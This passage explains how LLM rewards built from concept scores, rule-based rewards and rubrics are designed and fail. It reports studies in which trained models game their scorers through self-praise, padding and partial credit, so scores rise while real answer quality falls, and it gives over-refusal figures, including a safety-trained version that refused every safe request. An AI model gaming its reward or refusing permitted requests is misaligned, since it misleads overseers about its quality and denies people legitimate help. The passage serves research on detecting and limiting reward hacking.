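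Researchers who didn't know which chatbot had written which reply then compared three versions:

| Safety training | Replies without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human ratings of replies | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules gave the best balance, but a developer who worries more about unsafe replies than needless refusals could reasonably prefer the version trained on human ratings. A first attempt at that version refused every safe request in the evaluation because too few of the rated examples showed a refusal as a bad reply. The researchers had to add such examples before they could use the model for comparison.

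The method needed a capable scorer. The largest model judged 94% of the propositions correctly, the second-largest 75% and the smallest 44%. Accuracy also varied widely between propositions. The second-largest model was right about threatening language 98% of the time, but about whether a reply stated an inability to comply only 29% of the time. Chatbots trained with smaller scorers refused more safe requests, so the scorer's mistakes affected the chatbot's behaviour.

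### Weighing harms against benefits

Concept scores can also filter requests without training the chatbot. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyAnalyst*, built a system that judges whether an LLM would do harm by complying with a request. An LLM lists the people and groups who might be affected, the actions that could help or harm them, and the effects of each action. It rates every effect for likelihood, severity and immediacy. Harmful actions fall into 16 categories, such as deception and self-harm. The system then adds up

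harmfulness = Σ W(action) × W(likelihood) × W(severity) × discount

over all the effects. Benefits count as negative, and the discount reduces the influence of benefits and of delayed effects. The formula has 28 weights, which the researchers fitted to 250 harmful and 250 harmless requests. A positive total means the request is unsafe.

The request "Can you explain how phishing scams work?" scored −0.05, so the system narrowly classified it as safe. The largest harm, social damage to victims of fraud, added 0.21, and two financial losses added 0.07 each. The three largest benefits, all from people being better informed, subtracted 0.13 each, and many smaller effects made up the rest. Raising the weight for deception by a fifth would reverse this classification, but it would also raise the score of every other request for which the system lists deception as a harm.

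To save computation, Li and colleagues trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to imitate larger models, one to list harms and the other to list benefits. Five LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had produced the training data, which comprised 18.5 million features for 18,901 requests. A verdict still took 6.1 seconds, compared with 0.22 seconds for WildGuard, an ordinary safety classifier.

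SafetyAnalyst had an average F1 of 81.2 over six test sets, against 71.7 for WildGuard and 81.6 for GPT-4 when asked directly. The lead over WildGuard is less impressive because about 90% of the test requests came from sets that contain only unsafe requests, on which a system that flags everything gets a perfect score. WildGuard scored higher on the two sets that mix safe and unsafe requests, with 91.7 against 90.9 on plain requests and 85.5 against 79.6 on disguised ones. WildGuard's developers made those two sets, which may have helped it.

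The formula is easy to inspect. Its fitted weights, oddly, treat all harms above "minor" as equally severe, so a catastrophic harm counts no more than a significant one. Shuffling the severity ratings between effects lowered F1 only from 90.9 to 90.7.

The lists are less reliable. Online workers rated only 54% of the student's harmful effects as plausible. Based on its average numbers of stakeholders, actions and effects, the student also listed roughly 210 harmful effects for a typical harmful request and 90 for a harmless one, so the verdict may depend partly on the length of the list. If the student lists more harms because it already treats a request as harmful, that is another form of leakage.

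### When the score becomes a target

A scorer that works well on existing texts can fail once a model trains on its scores. Suppose a reply's reward is its true quality plus the scorer's error. Training favours replies with a higher total, whether that comes from quality or error. Early on, replies differ a lot in quality, so training mostly improves quality. As the replies get better and more alike, errors account for more of the remaining differences in reward.

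A popular training method called GRPO can make this worse. It samples a group of replies to the same prompt, often 8 or 16, and converts each reward into

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If the replies are all equally good, any differences in reward are errors, and dividing by the standard deviation makes them count as much as real differences would. Random errors push the model in different directions and partly cancel out, while repeatable errors push it the same way at every step. Concept scores are attractive for moderation because they are repeatable, but this also makes their mistakes easier to exploit.

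In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) showed this by making a scorer add a bonus of 0.5 whenever a reply had an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. The trained model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight experiments, usually sooner when the feature already tended to accompany good answers. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, the untrained model scored 42.8. Training without a bonus raised this to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

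Go and colleagues had earlier found some evidence that concept scores are less prone to this kind of failure. They treated an existing reward model's scores as the truth and trained other models on its preferences. They then used each trained model to pick the best of up to 256 replies, and checked whether the "true" score rose with the trained model's own. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.93 on both datasets for features rated by Flan-T5. For the ordinary reward model, it was 0.67 on conversations and 0.06 on Reddit. The logistic regression has only 14 weights, so it has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in its training data. But this was a mild test, because every reply came from an unchanged model that had never been trained to raise a score.

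### Training against rubrics

A rubric is a checklist for judging responses to one prompt. For a question about side effects, one item might be "mentions that the patient should stop the medication". An LLM marks each item as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of items met. The weights are part of the checklist, not fitted by regression. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) notes that checking the answer to a maths problem is a special case in which the rubric has a single item.

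Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. Every 25 steps, they asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 whether the model deserved the credit it had newly gained on each item. The table shows the share of this new credit that all three rejected.

| Scorer used in training | Medicine | Science |
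|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

Both scorers made the same kinds of mistakes. They accepted replies that met only part of an item, credited replies with claims they never stated, or accepted content that was only roughly on the right topic. Each kind accounted for about a third of the cases.

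A stronger scorer didn't solve the whole problem. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three outside models preferred the trained model's replies on 86% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's replies on 78% when they judged without it. They rated the trained model's replies as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The rubrics help explain this, because 90% of their weight rewarded a reply for containing something and under 9% for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could be wrong or bloated.

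Training for longer can undo earlier progress. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored a model's medical answers throughout training with both GPT-4o-mini, which was the training scorer, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. The score from Claude peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72% by step 600. On science questions, the score from Claude fell more than 21 points from its peak. Yang and colleagues point out that ordinary reward models show the same rise and fall.

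### Do separate scores resist this better than one?

Researchers disagree about how well splitting a reward into criteria protects it from exploitation. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that the split by itself makes the reward harder to exploit. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) claims only that the scorer's errors partly cancel out in the total if they are independent across criteria, while errors that the criteria share do not. For example, a scorer that is too generous to long replies will be too generous on nearly every criterion.

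In *AMARIS* (2026), models trained on separate criteria beat models trained on a single overall score from the same scorer by 1.2 to 3.9 points on seven benchmarks. But the system also improved its rubrics during training, which may account for some of the gain.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares the two approaches more directly, because it keeps the rubric the same and changes only how it combines the items. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, then measured how many rubric items its answers covered. They also measured how well the answers met separate criteria written by doctors, such as whether an answer clearly states that the user needs emergency care. Training on the sum of the rubric items raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered the score on the doctors' criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. Scoring the same rubric as a whole recovered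 nearly 40% of that loss.

The sum did badly because each item adds a fixed amount to the reward, however hard it is to satisfy. A reminder to drink water can add as much as a correct decision to send someone to hospital. The researchers showed this before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 cases. The table gives the average change in reward, in points. Rephrasing alone changed the reward by about 1 point.

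| Edit to the answer | Sum of items | Grouped items |
|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

With the sum, a model could delete the most important advice, add a medical term and still score higher. The paper's remedy, shown in the last column, sorts the items into two to five groups. An answer earns credit for a group only if it meets every item in the group and avoids a named failure, such as delaying urgent care. A model trained this way covered more items than the one trained on the sum. It scored 36.8 on the doctors' criteria, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The sum worked better in writing and everyday dialogue than in medicine, and judges without a rubric mostly preferred the model trained on the sum in those two areas.

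Logistic regression is readable because it adds up the concept scores, but the sum also lets a model make up for a serious failure with several easy successes. Rule-based rewards partly avoid this because they calculate the probability of a class, such as an ideal reply, by multiplying the probabilities of its conditions. Suppose an ideal reply must meet four conditions, each with a probability of 0.9. If one falls to 0.1, the average drops only from 0.9 to 0.7, but the product drops from 0.66 to 0.07.

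Yang and colleagues make the target harder to learn by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the rubric items at each training step, so that no item is rewarded every time. Dropping half of them raised the average score that Claude gave the largest model late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 on medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 on science, although the science score still fell by 16 points from its peak. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. Mahmoud and colleagues decide when to stop training by measuring how closely the model's ordinary behaviour resembles its behaviour when it can see the rubric. This measure needs no outside model, and in all four of their main runs it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in outside models' scores.

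### What an overseer gains

Readable weights are most useful for finding what a reward leaves out. Anyone who sorts rubric items by what they check can see before training that most of the reward comes from adding material. It is just as easy to see that SafetyAnalyst doesn't account for severity. But the weights can't show whether a scorer gives credit for half-met items, so someone has to check the scorer's answers against the replies.

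*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the outcome of training depends on how accurate the reward is among the best replies rather than on its average accuracy. A scorer that is right 94% of the time on a fixed test set may do much worse on the replies that training reinforces, so developers should have people check high-scoring replies from late in the run.

Rule-based rewards are almost perfectly repeatable because they are computed from token probabilities, but SafetyAnalyst's long written lists can differ between runs. They also vary with the model: for harmful requests, Gemini 1.5 Pro listed an average of 11 stakeholders and Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed 22, though the two sets of requests were not the same. Because the formula adds up every effect, anyone who replaces the model should refit the weights.

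A filter's policy is easy to change. If a developer edits SafetyAnalyst's weights, the new weights apply to the next request. With rule-based rewards, refitting the weights takes minutes, but the chatbot follows the old policy until the developer retrains it. Mu and colleagues still found this faster than collecting new human ratings, because problems with those ratings had often become clear only after training.

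In all of these systems, a person can check how the scores combine but not how the LLM produced them. Mu and colleagues warn that replacing human feedback with an LLM's reduces human supervision and may magnify the LLM's biases. A chatbot trained against a scorer also learns to do well on that particular scorer, which makes its scores harder to trust. By the end of the medical run in *Rubric Dropout*, the training scorer credited the model with 72% of the rubric, while Claude credited it with about 28%. A developer who wants to monitor a trained chatbot therefore needs a scorer that wasn't used to train it. That scorer may make some of the same mistakes as the first, so people still have to label some of the replies.
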